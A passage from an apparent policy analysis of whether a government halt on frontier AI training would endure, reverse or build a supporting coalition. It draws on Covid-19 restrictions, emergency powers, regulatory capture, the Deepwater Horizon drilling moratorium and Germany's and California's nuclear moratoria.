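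An existing agency could do the monitoring. The Commerce Department already administers export controls on advanced chips, and Congress could require cloud companies to report large training runs to it. The choice of agency matters for Higgs's mechanism because the staff of a new office with its own budget and inspectors would have good reason to argue for its survival, while export officials who handle AI as an extra task might be glad to give it up.

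Emergency agencies have a mixed record of lasting. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the 2001 attacks, still exists. The War Industries Board, which directed American manufacturing in the First World War, closed within two months of the armistice. Even if an AI agency survived, the halt might not. The state could keep the agency's inspectors, its register of chips and its right to enter laboratories while allowing every training run to go ahead.

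Some supporters of AI limits might still accept powers that outlast the emergency. Posner and Vermeule argue in *Emergencies and political change* that emergencies can free a government from a rigid status quo, and that this can do good. An agency that already knows where the chips are could impose a second halt much faster than the first.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

Civil libertarians see the same agency as the problem. A register of large computing projects would show officials what companies and universities are working on, and perhaps what journalists or political groups are working on too, if they rented enough chips. The monitoring would also tend to spread as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^23 after ten years, which ten A100 chips running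 at their rated speed could perform in a year. A government that still wanted to keep that ability out of private hands would have to monitor small businesses, and eventually some homes.

A halt could also leave some actors with models that others may not build. An official who can halt any model can also exempt a company that supports the president. If the government kept training its own systems during a halt, it could gain abilities that nobody else had. The finding that rights suffer more where emergencies are easy to declare is a reason to worry about a power to halt models on little evidence.

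Supporters can partly answer this objection. Officials can count computing operations without learning what a model is for. Congress could also make the monitoring powers expire with the halt, though judging by the Patriot Act, an expiry date probably won't be enough unless somebody is prepared to oppose renewal. Leaving AI alone could also concentrate power in a few companies.

### Measures that burden rich domestic firms

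Most of this evidence concerns powers over foreigners, or over individuals who can't afford to fight them. The Brennan Center lists all but seven of the 91 declarations as involving the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with foreign threats. The Iranian government has no votes in Congress, and a phone customer may never learn that an agency has his records. A developer that loses a training run, however, knows what it has lost and can hire lawyers immediately.

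Three of those seven declarations dealt with a disaster or disease at home, and none has lasted. George W. Bush suspended wage rules for construction workers after Hurricane Katrina and restored them within two months. No president appears to have renewed the 2009 emergency over swine flu. The Covid-19 emergency ran for three years, until Congress voted to end it in April 2023. Three cases don't prove much, but they look very different from the sanctions.

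Measures that cost businesses money have also met more resistance. In 1921 the Supreme Court upheld emergency rent control in Washington, D.C., but it turned against the same policy three years later, in a case brought by the owner of an apartment building. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* calls this approach "ex post sunsetting", in which a court treats the duration of an emergency as a question of fact and can end a measure once the emergency has passed. Importers also sued over the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. He ended many of those tariffs in February 2026, but in March he renewed the emergency he had declared over trade deficits.

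Defenders of the entrenchment view can reply that much of the government's power is informal and doesn't need an order. A developer that has been through one halt knows there could be another, and it may show officials its next model before release without being asked, because the same government grants export licences and buys software. Washington's informal review of new models may be an early case of this. Old orders can also come back. In 2020 Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid. Biden suspended it for 90 days in 2021, and nobody seems to have formally renewed or ended it. In August 2026 Trump declared a new emergency on the same subject, which the law firm Akin Gump called the *Return of the Bulk-Power Executive Order*.

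Informal power of this kind may well last, because it burdens companies so little that they have no reason to resist it. For the same reason, it is a poor substitute for a halt. A company can stop cooperating when a new model is worth more to it than the government's goodwill, and outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are still looking for dangerous abilities or have started looking for useful ones.

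## The view that emergency measures are soon reversed

The reversal view is that opponents undo a measure once the fear that prompted it has faded. This view is most plausible for measures that cost organised businesses money, which the entrenchment view explains least well. The best evidence for it comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, after which many American states lifted their restrictions and then cut back the powers used to impose them.

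### Why support should peak early

Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that the public's sense of crisis depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. In the pre-problem stage, the danger already exists, but mostly only specialists worry about it. Then some event frightens people, but they are enthusiastic and confident that the government can fix the problem. Next they realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from whatever is causing the problem. Interest then gradually declines as people become discouraged or bored and a newer issue takes over the news. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

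If a model knocked out a regional power grid, the President would probably order a halt during the alarmed stage. People would start to notice the halt's drawbacks when hospitals learned that a promised diagnostic model was delayed, or when falling technology shares reduced the value of pension funds.

Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority at any one time, that result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and that aren't exciting for long. Frontier AI meets the second condition, since it clearly benefits powerful companies. It fits the other two less well, because a catastrophe could hurt almost everyone and new models keep AI in the news, though not necessarily its dangers.

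The political scientist John Kingdon wrote in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a government is likely to adopt a policy when people recognise a problem, experts have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. He called this a policy window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes these windows as brief, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most close before anyone can use them. A window can close because the crisis has passed, the problem seems fixed, or no single proposal has emerged, according to a summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners.

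Downs and Kingdon together imply that support for a halt will peak within weeks of an incident. A president who can act alone may impose one while support is highest. Congress needs longer, so it will probably vote on a permanent law after support has started to fall.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose public alarm stands at 100 on the day of the blackout and halves every three months, while the burden people notice starts at 10 and rises by 10 a month. Alarm exceeds burden for about three and a half months, so a six-month halt becomes unpopular with more than two months to run.

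### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

A halt can be at risk of reversal even while most people still want it. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue an interest their members share, because each member gets the benefit whether or not he helps, and his help makes almost no difference. In a small group, one member may have so much at stake that lobbying is worthwhile for him even if he does it alone.

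James Q. Wilson used a similar idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) to classify policies by who bears the costs and who benefits. Safety rules often concentrate costs on an industry and spread benefits across everyone else. Wilson thought such rules usually passed only when a campaigner used a scandal or disaster to rally the public. The agency that enforces the rule then has to deal with a hostile industry every day, long after the public has lost interest.

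Suppose, again with invented figures, that a six-month halt costs four developers $5 billion each and lowers every American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If we value each death avoided at $10 million, which is close to the figures US agencies use, the halt is worth $100 to each of 340 million people. That is $34 billion in total, compared with the developers' combined loss of $20 billion.

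But a developer that can raise the chance of an immediate end to the halt by two percentage points gains $100 million on average, so it can spend tens of millions on lawyers and lobbyists and still profit. A citizen whose letter to Congress raises the chance of keeping the halt by one in a million gains a hundredth of a cent. Many people write such letters anyway out of conviction, and rich donors can pay for lobbyists to defend the halt. A developer would need neither conviction nor donations, because it could treat lobbying as an ordinary business expense.

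### Why success weakens support

When a halt works, people don't see the disaster it prevented, but they can easily see the lost revenue and delayed products, which the companies can quantify.

Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that the halted models are dangerous, and that if they are, continuing without a halt would have had a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster within six months. Six quiet months under an effective halt shouldn't change their estimate, because the halt would have prevented a disaster even if the models were dangerous. But someone who overlooks the halt and treats the quiet as evidence of safety will lower their estimate from 50 percent to 29 percent. The better the halt works, the more often people will have a chance to make this mistake.

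Voters seem to undervalue prevention. In a 2009 study of American presidential elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a natural disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about fifteen dollars in later damage.

Research on Covid-19 shows signs of the same problem. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* cites a survey of eight countries by Jørgensen and colleagues, who found that people grew more tired of the pandemic as time passed and rules became stricter, but also when the disease became less severe. *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support* (Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a British survey in which people judged the threat of Covid-19 by the size of the government's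 response. If people judge AI in the same way, easing a halt slightly could persuade them that the danger has passed, and support for the rest of it would fall. But the survey had only 212 participants, and the same tendency would help a government that kept its halt strict.

### Public support for Covid-19 restrictions

Support for COVID-19 restrictions was very high at first. In April 2020 the COVID-19 Consortium (2020), a group of American researchers, found that 94 percent of people approved of asking everyone to stay at home and avoid gatherings, and 83 percent approved of closing most businesses.

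Support then fell quickly. About 8 in 10 Americans favoured stay-at-home orders in April, 6 in 10 in May and half in June, according to polls reported in FOX 5 New York's *Poll*. Over the same period, the share who were at least moderately worried about infection fell only from 78 to 68 percent, about a third as far. People seem to have been reacting to the burden of the orders, or to the reopening already under way, as well as to a fading sense of danger.

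Support also fell more among Republicans than among Democrats. AP-NORC's *Majority disapprove of coronavirus protests* reports that Republican support for stay-at-home orders fell from 70 percent in late April to 57 percent in May, while Democratic support fell from 91 to 84 percent. WSLS (2020) reported that by late June only 3 in 10 Republicans supported the orders, compared with about twice that share of Democrats.

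Evidence from a longer period is less favourable to the reversal view. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* (de Wit, de Ridder and colleagues, 2023) cites a US survey in which support for social distancing fell from 89 percent in April 2020 to 79 percent in July, but was still 78 percent in November. The paper's own study, in the Netherlands, used twelve surveys between April 2020 and May 2021, in which 54,010 participants rated the measures then in force on a scale from 1 to 5. Average scores stayed above 3 throughout, and support did not decline gradually across all measures. Hygiene rules were more popular than limits on visitors or foreign travel. The participants were more educated than the Dutch public, and many came from existing health panels, so they may have been unusually patient with the measures.

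A later Dutch study, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, ran until March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell roughly in line with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy, which is hard to reconcile with a cycle in which people simply get bored.

A halt to training might affect the general public more like a hygiene rule than a lockdown, because most people would go on using the models they already have. The public might therefore tolerate it for longer than they tolerated stay-at-home orders. Developers would bear most of the burden, and they are much better organised than members of the public who disliked lockdowns. A long halt could still lose public support. De Wit and colleagues describe a German experiment in which making a lockdown longer reduced public acceptance much more than making it more extensive did.

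### The legislative backlash

Some states went further than lifting the restrictions and limited emergency authority itself. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023), at Temple University, reviewed 1,531 bills on emergency health powers introduced in the fifty states and Washington, D.C., between January 2021 and 20 May 2022. Of these, 191 became law. Sixty-five of the laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, while 17, in 12 states, strengthened it.

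Other counts differ because they use different definitions. Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022), in *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, counted 21 states that had limited the emergency orders of governors or state health officials. Their method favoured speed over accuracy. According to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Research Protocol for Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency* (2022), one researcher coded each state and a supervisor checked only a sample, so the data suit an overview better than a study of effects. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts 15 states whose legislatures cut governors' powers in particular. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021) summarises a news review that covered public-health powers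 more generally and had already counted 26 states by September 2021.

Many of the new laws end an emergency after a set period, such as 21 days in Montana or 90 in Ohio, unless the legislature extends it. In Pennsylvania, the Republican legislature tried to end a Democratic governor's emergency without giving him a chance to veto its decision, but the state's supreme court refused to allow it. The legislature then proposed amendments to the state constitution that would give it control over any emergency longer than 21 days, and voters approved them in May 2021 by about 52 to 48 percent.

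Organised interests helped, as Olson would have expected. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, promoted a model bill that seems to have inspired dozens of state bills, according to KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat*. When North Dakota's legislature took up a series of such bills, the state had no health director to argue against them, because three had resigned in 2020.

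The new limits have lasted. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that at least 15 laws in 11 states restrict the declaration of public health emergencies, while Americans worry about hantavirus and Ebola. Some experts welcome the changes. James Hodge, a public-health lawyer at Arizona State University, told NPR they build in accountability for very restrictive measures. Supporters of an AI halt have reason to worry about this precedent, because an unpopular first halt could leave the government with less power to stop the next dangerous model.

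The backlash doesn't fit the reversal view perfectly. It was strongest where Democratic governors faced Republican legislatures, so party conflict may explain as much of it as fatigue does. Only about 12 percent of the 539 bills to limit public-health authority became law, and courts mostly upheld the pandemic restrictions. Schwab shows that governors' emergency powers had grown for two centuries before the pandemic. A defender of the entrenchment view can therefore treat the backlash as one setback in a long expansion of those powers.

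### Renewed attention and lasting agencies

Another incident can renew attention, as the later Dutch study suggests. Suppose that, in the earlier example of alarm and burden, a second blackout after three months puts alarm back at 100. Support then lasts until just after the fifth month. The second incident adds less than two months because the burden has kept rising. Frequent incidents could keep a halt popular for a long time, but a halt that works should make incidents rarer.

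A measure can also last without much public attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compares public concern with the organisational activity of US agencies and finds that the activity peaks when concern is greatest or just after. A burst of attention can therefore leave behind an agency that keeps working after the public has lost interest. Downs himself expected new programmes to survive into the post-problem stage.

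His own example, the environment, largely supports his view. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 percent by the middle of the decade. The carmakers said they couldn't meet the deadlines, and officials and Congress postponed them more than once. But the law survived, and new cars became far cleaner. Concentrated costs delayed this measure without ending it, although a delay would matter much more for a six-month halt.

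### What would count against either view

Polls can't show whether the reversal view or the entrenchment view is right, because attention would fall under both. A better test would be a halt that costs developers a lot, has no expiry date, and has gone a year without another incident. The test also requires that news coverage of AI dangers has returned to its earlier level and that nobody has shown the danger is gone. If officials still enforce the halt at that point, that would favor the entrenchment view, while lifting it or exempting most of the companies it covered would favor the reversal view.

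If a president lifts the halt while the public is still alarmed, because a foreign laboratory has caught up, fading attention can't explain the reversal. A government may also lift the restriction but keep the powers behind it, and then each view is right about one of the two. The states that cut their governors' powers after Covid-19 reversed both the restrictions and the powers.

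## The view that lasting measures depend on the coalitions they create

Few organised groups wanted the Covid-19 restrictions to continue. Delivery firms and makers of video-call software earned more while people stayed at home, but there is little sign that they lobbied to extend the restrictions. On the coalition view, a measure needs organised defenders to last once public fear has faded, which helps explain why states could undo the restrictions so easily. A licensing system for AI would probably create many more such defenders than a pause would.

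### How a policy changes its own politics

E. E. Schattschneider, who studied American tariffs, wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". An industry that grows up behind a tariff will fight to keep it, while importers hurt by the tariff may go out of business and stop opposing it. Political scientists now call this policy feedback. Pierson (1993) explains in *When Effect Becomes Cause* that a policy gives people resources and incentives and influences how they understand a problem. After Congress made Civil War pensions more generous, for example, veterans organised to demand better ones. Opponents can organise too, as they did when Congress regulated many industries at once in the early 1970s. Business executives noticed how much they had in common and built up lobbies that represented all of them, such as the Business Roundtable.

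People also make commitments that are expensive to reverse. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired. If Ronald Reagan had replaced this system with private savings, one generation would have had to pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own. Britain's earnings-related pensions were less developed, so Margaret Thatcher could shift people into private ones much more easily.

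Pierson admits that such examples are easy to find and that nobody knows how common the effect is. Much of the later research also concerns welfare programmes, which send money to millions of voters. A restriction on frontier AI takes money from a few companies, so the first groups to organise may well be hostile to it. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, argue that before recommending a policy, analysts should consider whether it is likely to produce self-reinforcing or self-undermining feedback.

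### Why airline deregulation lasted and tax reform eroded

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik asks why some American reforms endure while others fall apart after a triumphant start. He considers a reform sustainable if it keeps its structure and still follows its core principles under pressure for change. In his view, this usually requires the reform to break up the institutions that served the old interests and lead new groups to invest in the new arrangement.

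Airline deregulation did both. The Civil Aeronautics Board had decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it held elaborate hearings even on requests to add flights between two cities. In October 1978 Jimmy Carter signed a law that phased out these controls, and the board closed at the end of 1984. New airlines entered the market, old ones rebuilt their networks around large hubs, and several famous carriers went bankrupt. By then, returning to the old system would have wrecked many investments, and there was no board left to run it.

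The Tax Reform Act of 1986 started with more goodwill. Congress abolished or reduced dozens of tax breaks and used the money to lower tax rates, and members of both parties applauded as Reagan signed it. But the congressional tax committees could still hand out new breaks, and the industries that had lost theirs could still ask for them. Over the next twenty years, Congress created new breaks for capital gains, education savings and energy companies. Millions of people had gained from lower rates, but few had built a business that depended on a simple tax code. Patashnik says the coalition behind the act disintegrated, although Mehrotra and Bayer point out that later Congresses never completely overturned the act.

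Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes Patashnik's mixed verdict on the federal purchasing reforms of the 1990s. The reforms abolished a forum where losing bidders could challenge computer contracts, and they won support from new suppliers. But the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress had the same incentives as before.

A simpler explanation for the airline case is that deregulation worked. In *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, Borenstein and Rose (2014) discuss later calls to regulate airlines again and find little reason to second-guess deregulation. The political scientist David Mayhew, quoted in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013), suspects that what matters most is whether a new policy seems to work. The parallel with AI is also imperfect because deregulation freed companies to invest, whereas a halt forbids them to.

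### Campaigners and the firms that profit

A restriction can still attract business support if it hurts some companies less than their rivals. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups did not have to meet to support the same laws. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argues that social regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporter. The moral campaigners provide a respectable public argument and monitor enforcement, while the firms provide money.

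Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of dirty eastern coal, because clean western coal lost much of its advantage. Yandle also describes how logging limits to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal timberland in the Pacific Northwest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, and its quarterly profit rose 81 percent as lumber prices rose sharply.

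These examples show that such alliances exist, but not that a rule needs one to last, because Yandle doesn't compare them with rules that survived without any firm profiting. He also expects the alliances to break up when technology or costs change. Microwave and satellite links, for instance, made AT&T's telephone monopoly harder to defend. In the magazine Reason, Yandle has since called AI regulation a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem.

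### Five conditions that can be tested

Legislators can try to plan for a coalition. Climate policy is a useful guide because it also imposes costs on a few industries for a widely shared benefit. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and in 2009 the European Union adopted binding limits. The industry was divided because German makers of heavy cars wanted slower progress than makers of smaller ones.

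A climate law has to be firm enough for companies to invest expecting it to last, but flexible enough for officials to update it as technology changes. A compute licensing law could do both by fixing the duty to hold a licence and letting officials raise or lower the threshold.

If the coalition view is right, a costly measure should last longer when more of these conditions hold:

- *Organised beneficiaries.* Some organised group would lose money or jobs if the measure ended, and it lobbies to keep it.
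- *Divided opponents.* The companies that must obey the measure disagree in public about whether to repeal it.
- *Support in both parties.* Members of both parties vote for the measure, and some in each still defend it after the next election.
- *A staffed and funded agency.* Officials have enough people and money to enforce the measure, and one hostile budget can't take them away.
- *Losers who can adapt.* The companies that bear the cost receive compensation, find other profitable work, or close.

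The view would be less plausible if measures that met most of these conditions disappeared as quickly as those that met none. Researchers would have to check the conditions in a measure's first year or two, before they knew how long it lasted, because otherwise they could always find a coalition behind a measure that had lasted.

The evidence is weaker for some conditions than for others. The 1986 tax act had support in both parties and still eroded. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that laws were more likely to persist in their original form if one party controlled the government when they passed. Other research they cite found that a programme's chances of survival change when the party make-up of Congress does, a risk that support in both parties should reduce. As for the agency, Patashnik concludes that strong administration isn't enough,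 according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, but it may still be necessary because opponents who can't repeal a law can deny it funding.

### Who would defend a licence, and who would defend a pause

Licensing can lead a company that opposed the law to defend it. Suppose a licence to train frontier models costs a developer $150 million to obtain, mostly for testing and security, and $40 million a year to keep, and that without the law, new rivals would enter the market and cut the developer's profit by $100 million a year. Once it has a licence, the developer is $60 million a year better off with the law, but it needs two and a half years to recover the initial cost, so it might well lobby against the bill. But after it has paid, it can't get the $150 million back, and repeal would cost it $60 million a year.

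This depends on the licence keeping rivals away. If new competitors would take only $30 million a year, repeal would leave the developer $10 million better off. Foreign laboratories could weaken the protection, and so could training methods that produce comparable models below the compute threshold.

Licensing would also benefit people other than the licensed developers. Auditors would earn fees from testing models, and security firms would sell the protection that a licence requires. Agency staff would have careers to defend, and would learn to judge models, a skill the government could use again. Pierson thinks a policy is most likely to build such specialised skills when officials have to do intrusive and complex work, and inspecting an AI laboratory fits that description quite well.

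A general training pause would do much less to build a coalition. Companies that train smaller models or sell services built on existing ones could benefit, and safety researchers might get more money and time. But few people would found a testing company around a rule due to end in six months. Airlines had years to rebuild their networks after deregulation in 1978, whereas a short pause would end before many people had adapted to it. Developers, meanwhile, would already have bought chips and signed electricity contracts expecting training to continue, so policy feedback would work against the pause from the first day.

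Licensing also divides the industry more than a pause does. Large laboratories that can afford the tests may accept a rule that start-ups hate, and developers who publish their models' weights may object to rules that suit companies selling access. A pause stops all frontier developers and threatens the chipmakers and cloud companies that supply them, which gives them a common cause, much as the regulations of the early 1970s did for American business. A pause could still split developers if some were far behind and hoped to catch up. An order halting a single model would divide them more than a pause, because rivals could pick up that model's customers.

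Neither a licensing statute nor a pause ordered by a president is automatically better at winning support from both parties. The statute gives the parties more to bargain over, including fees, thresholds and exemptions. A later president can also end the pause alone, but can't repeal the statute without Congress.

Licensing also makes it easier to fund an agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, and an AI licensing office could do the same. Inspectors enforcing a pause would have no applicants to charge and would depend on Congress for funding.

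Licensing and a pause probably differ most for the companies they hurt. A developer subject to licensing can spend money to comply or stay below the threshold, whereas one subject to a pause can't resume training until the halt ends, whatever it does. The government could rent the idle chips for safety research, but compensating companies in full would be expensive and would reward them for building models that officials consider dangerous.

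The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act shows how a law can fail when people pay for it before they benefit. Congress passed it in 1988 to protect older Americans from very large medical bills. Better-off retirees faced a new surtax from 1989, while most of the prescription-drug coverage wasn't due until 1991. Many of them already had private insurance and saw little gain. After furious protests, Congress repealed the act about sixteen months after it passed. A pause would also impose its burdens before it brought benefits.

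A pause can gain some of the support that licensing has if it leads to a licensing system, as the pause proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would. Auditors and the new regulator's staff would have a reason to defend the pause, though they would also want the preparations to finish so that their regular work could begin.

Licensing could still fail in its early years because today's leaders can't bind their successors, a commitment problem Patashnik describes. If developers expect the next government to repeal the law, they will put off spending the $150 million and lobby for repeal instead, so the coalition that could have saved the law never forms.

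### The danger of capture

The main objection to this strategy is that the groups that keep a licensing rule in place may also take control of it, which economists call regulatory capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board is a textbook case. Its licensing system lasted about forty years and had loyal defenders among the airlines it regulated. In that time the board never admitted a new major airline, and by the end it did more to protect airlines from competition than to serve passengers.

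An AI licensing office would be vulnerable to capture by the laboratories because it would need their help. Pierson notes that a private group gains influence over a policy when the policy's success depends on information or skilled staff that the group controls. Most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and officials might hope to work there later. Yandle adds that existing producers often get easier standards than newcomers. A captured office might demand two years of tests from a start-up while letting an established laboratory release a similar model under an old licence.

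The harm depends on what the companies want from the office. If they mainly use it to keep out rivals, customers pay more and power becomes more concentrated, but the remaining models may still face serious tests, so the rule could still serve part of its safety purpose. If the companies get the tests relaxed, the licence stops protecting anyone and may make dangerous models look safe.

Independent auditors are one safeguard, but they have a reason to please developers who choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy at factories in Gujarat, India. They assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI licensing office could copy this arrangement, though establishing what a model might do is much harder than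 rechecking the smoke from a chimney.

Public reporting would help campaigners notice when the office favours a company. The office could publish every licence, refusal and exemption with its reasons, and record which officials had worked for developers. It would have to withhold some test results, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could be dangerous. A second group of experts with security clearance could review the withheld results.

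Open entry would most directly address the problem of protected incumbents. The law could set no limit on the number of licences, apply the same tests to old and new developers, and require a decision by a fixed date. But this would also make a licence less valuable to the companies that hold it. In the invented example, if open entry meant that the developer gained $30 million a year from reduced competition instead of $100 million, it would stop defending the law and seek its repeal.

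A licensing law with open entry would need to offer companies something other than protection from rivals. It could offer a single national standard, which Yandle says industries with national markets prefer to unpredictable decisions by judges. Developers might defend a licence that spared them fifty sets of state rules or limited their liability for accidents. Many safety campaigners would dislike that bargain, because states and courts would have less power to step in if the federal office later became weak.

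## What happened to earlier moratoria in energy, biology and weapons

No government has yet ordered a general halt to AI training, so evidence on how long one might last must come from other fields. Governments have stopped oil drilling, shut down reactors, cut off research money and given up nuclear tests. Of the six cases here, the shortest-lived order was in force for 25 days before a judge blocked it, while a California law of 1976 was still in force in 2025. The coalition view explains the six cases only slightly better than the other views do. For most of their duration, the two longest moratoria ruled out things that few people badly wanted to do, an advantage that a halt to AI would lack.

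### Two emergency orders that lost in court

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. On 28 May the Secretary of the Interior, Ken Salazar, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, under a statute that lets his department stop work that threatens serious harm. The order halted 33 rigs and froze new permits in waters where companies held roughly 4,500 leases. Wells already producing oil could continue.

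Hornbeck Offshore, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued on 7 June along with about 40 other companies. Fifteen days later Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana granted a preliminary injunction in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). He objected that the department hadn't justified this blanket halt, but he didn't decide whether the statute allows one. The safety report behind the moratorium discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500 feet. Most of the halted rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion, and he saw no sign that officials had considered suspending rigs one at a time. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. The report also gave the impression that seven outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, but five of them had never agreed to it.

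The injunction probably changed very little at sea. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and one of his officials repeated this at a meeting with the industry six days later. A company lawyer at the meeting took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013). On 12 July Salazar replaced the first order with one that was just as broad but gave fuller reasons and more evidence. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) states that the new order applied to rigs based on their equipment instead of water depth, and that it would end by 30 November. Feldman later held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000. The Fifth Circuit reversed him because he had forbidden officials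 to enforce the first order but not to issue another.

Salazar lifted the second order on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then BP had sealed the well, and the department had new rules on well design, blowout preventers and training. The terms in the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010) required each operator's chief executive to certify that the company followed the rules, and the operator to show that it could contain a blowout. *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, on the website of IADC, the drilling contractors' trade association, reports that some companies called the rules a "de facto moratorium". The agency in charge approved the first deepwater permit under the new standards on 28 February 2011 (BOEMRE, 2011), nine months after the start of a halt meant to last six.

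It is hard to say whether this counts as a reversal, but it looks more like a measure that did its job than a retreat. The halt was supposed to buy time for safety rules, and the rules arrived before it ended. Still, Salazar was certainly under pressure and may have welcomed a reason to end it. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, a Democrat like the President, said that the moratorium could do the Gulf Coast more harm than the spill. *Drilling ban may temporarily cost 8,000-12,000 jobs, panel told* (Snow, 2010) also gives the government's estimate of the loss in oil and gas spending, $1.8 billion.

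In March 2011, days after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced a three-month shutdown of Germany's oldest reactors. The states had to issue the orders, under a provision of the Atomic Energy Act on dangers at nuclear plants. According to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*, the environment ministry of Hesse told the energy company RWE on 18 March to close its two reactors at Biblis, and RWE complied but went to court.

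RWE won in February 2013. According to Power Magazine, the Hessian court found that the ministry had failed to hear the company first and had exceeded its discretion. A federal court dismissed the state's appeal about a year later, which made the ruling final (World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* quotes its finding that the shutdown was "formally unlawful"). Biblis still did not reopen. In the summer of 2011, while the case was pending, parliament had passed a law to close every German reactor by the end of 2022, with votes from the governing parties and most of the opposition. Wieland's *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* (2014) explains that RWE never restarted Biblis A after the three months, and that its generating licence then expired under the new law. The last German reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

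The companies also challenged the statute, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). The court even let Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, claim a property right that normally protects private owners. The court's press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), adds that the law violated that right in part, mainly because RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use up the amounts of electricity that earlier laws had allotted to them. Parliament's first attempt at a remedy never took effect, and in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) the court told it to try again.

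Germany finally agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion, including €1.425 billion for Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE, Clean Energy Wire reported. In return the companies dropped all their cases, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. One of the four, EnBW, had earlier sought €261 million over the original three-month shutdown. It lost because it hadn't immediately used every legal means of preventing the damage, DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reports. Such a rule gives companies a reason to sue over a halt immediately, even if the halt is popular and they would rather stay on good terms with the government.

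The German closures after Fukushima lasted partly because Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party and a growing wind and solar industry. A 2002 law had set out a nuclear phase-out, which Merkel's government had postponed as recently as 2010. When fear of an accident rose again, she could return to a policy that already had supporters. Campaigners for an AI pause have draft bills but no earlier law to return to.

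### California's condition that nobody has met

In 1976 California's legislature barred the approval of new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The case is relevant here because the moratorium ends when that condition is met rather than on a set date. No accident prompted the law and it went through the ordinary legislative process, so it was not really an emergency measure. Campaigners had put a stricter measure on the June ballot, which voters rejected days after the legislature passed its own version.

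The utility PG&E argued that California had no power to impose a moratorium on new nuclear plants, because federal law leaves nuclear safety to federal regulators. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). A state may not regulate radiation safety, but the Court accepted California's explanation that it was worried about cost, because plants with nowhere to send their waste could become very expensive to run. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, writes that the ruling surprised many observers, since the Court sided with the federal nuclear regulator in two other cases that term.

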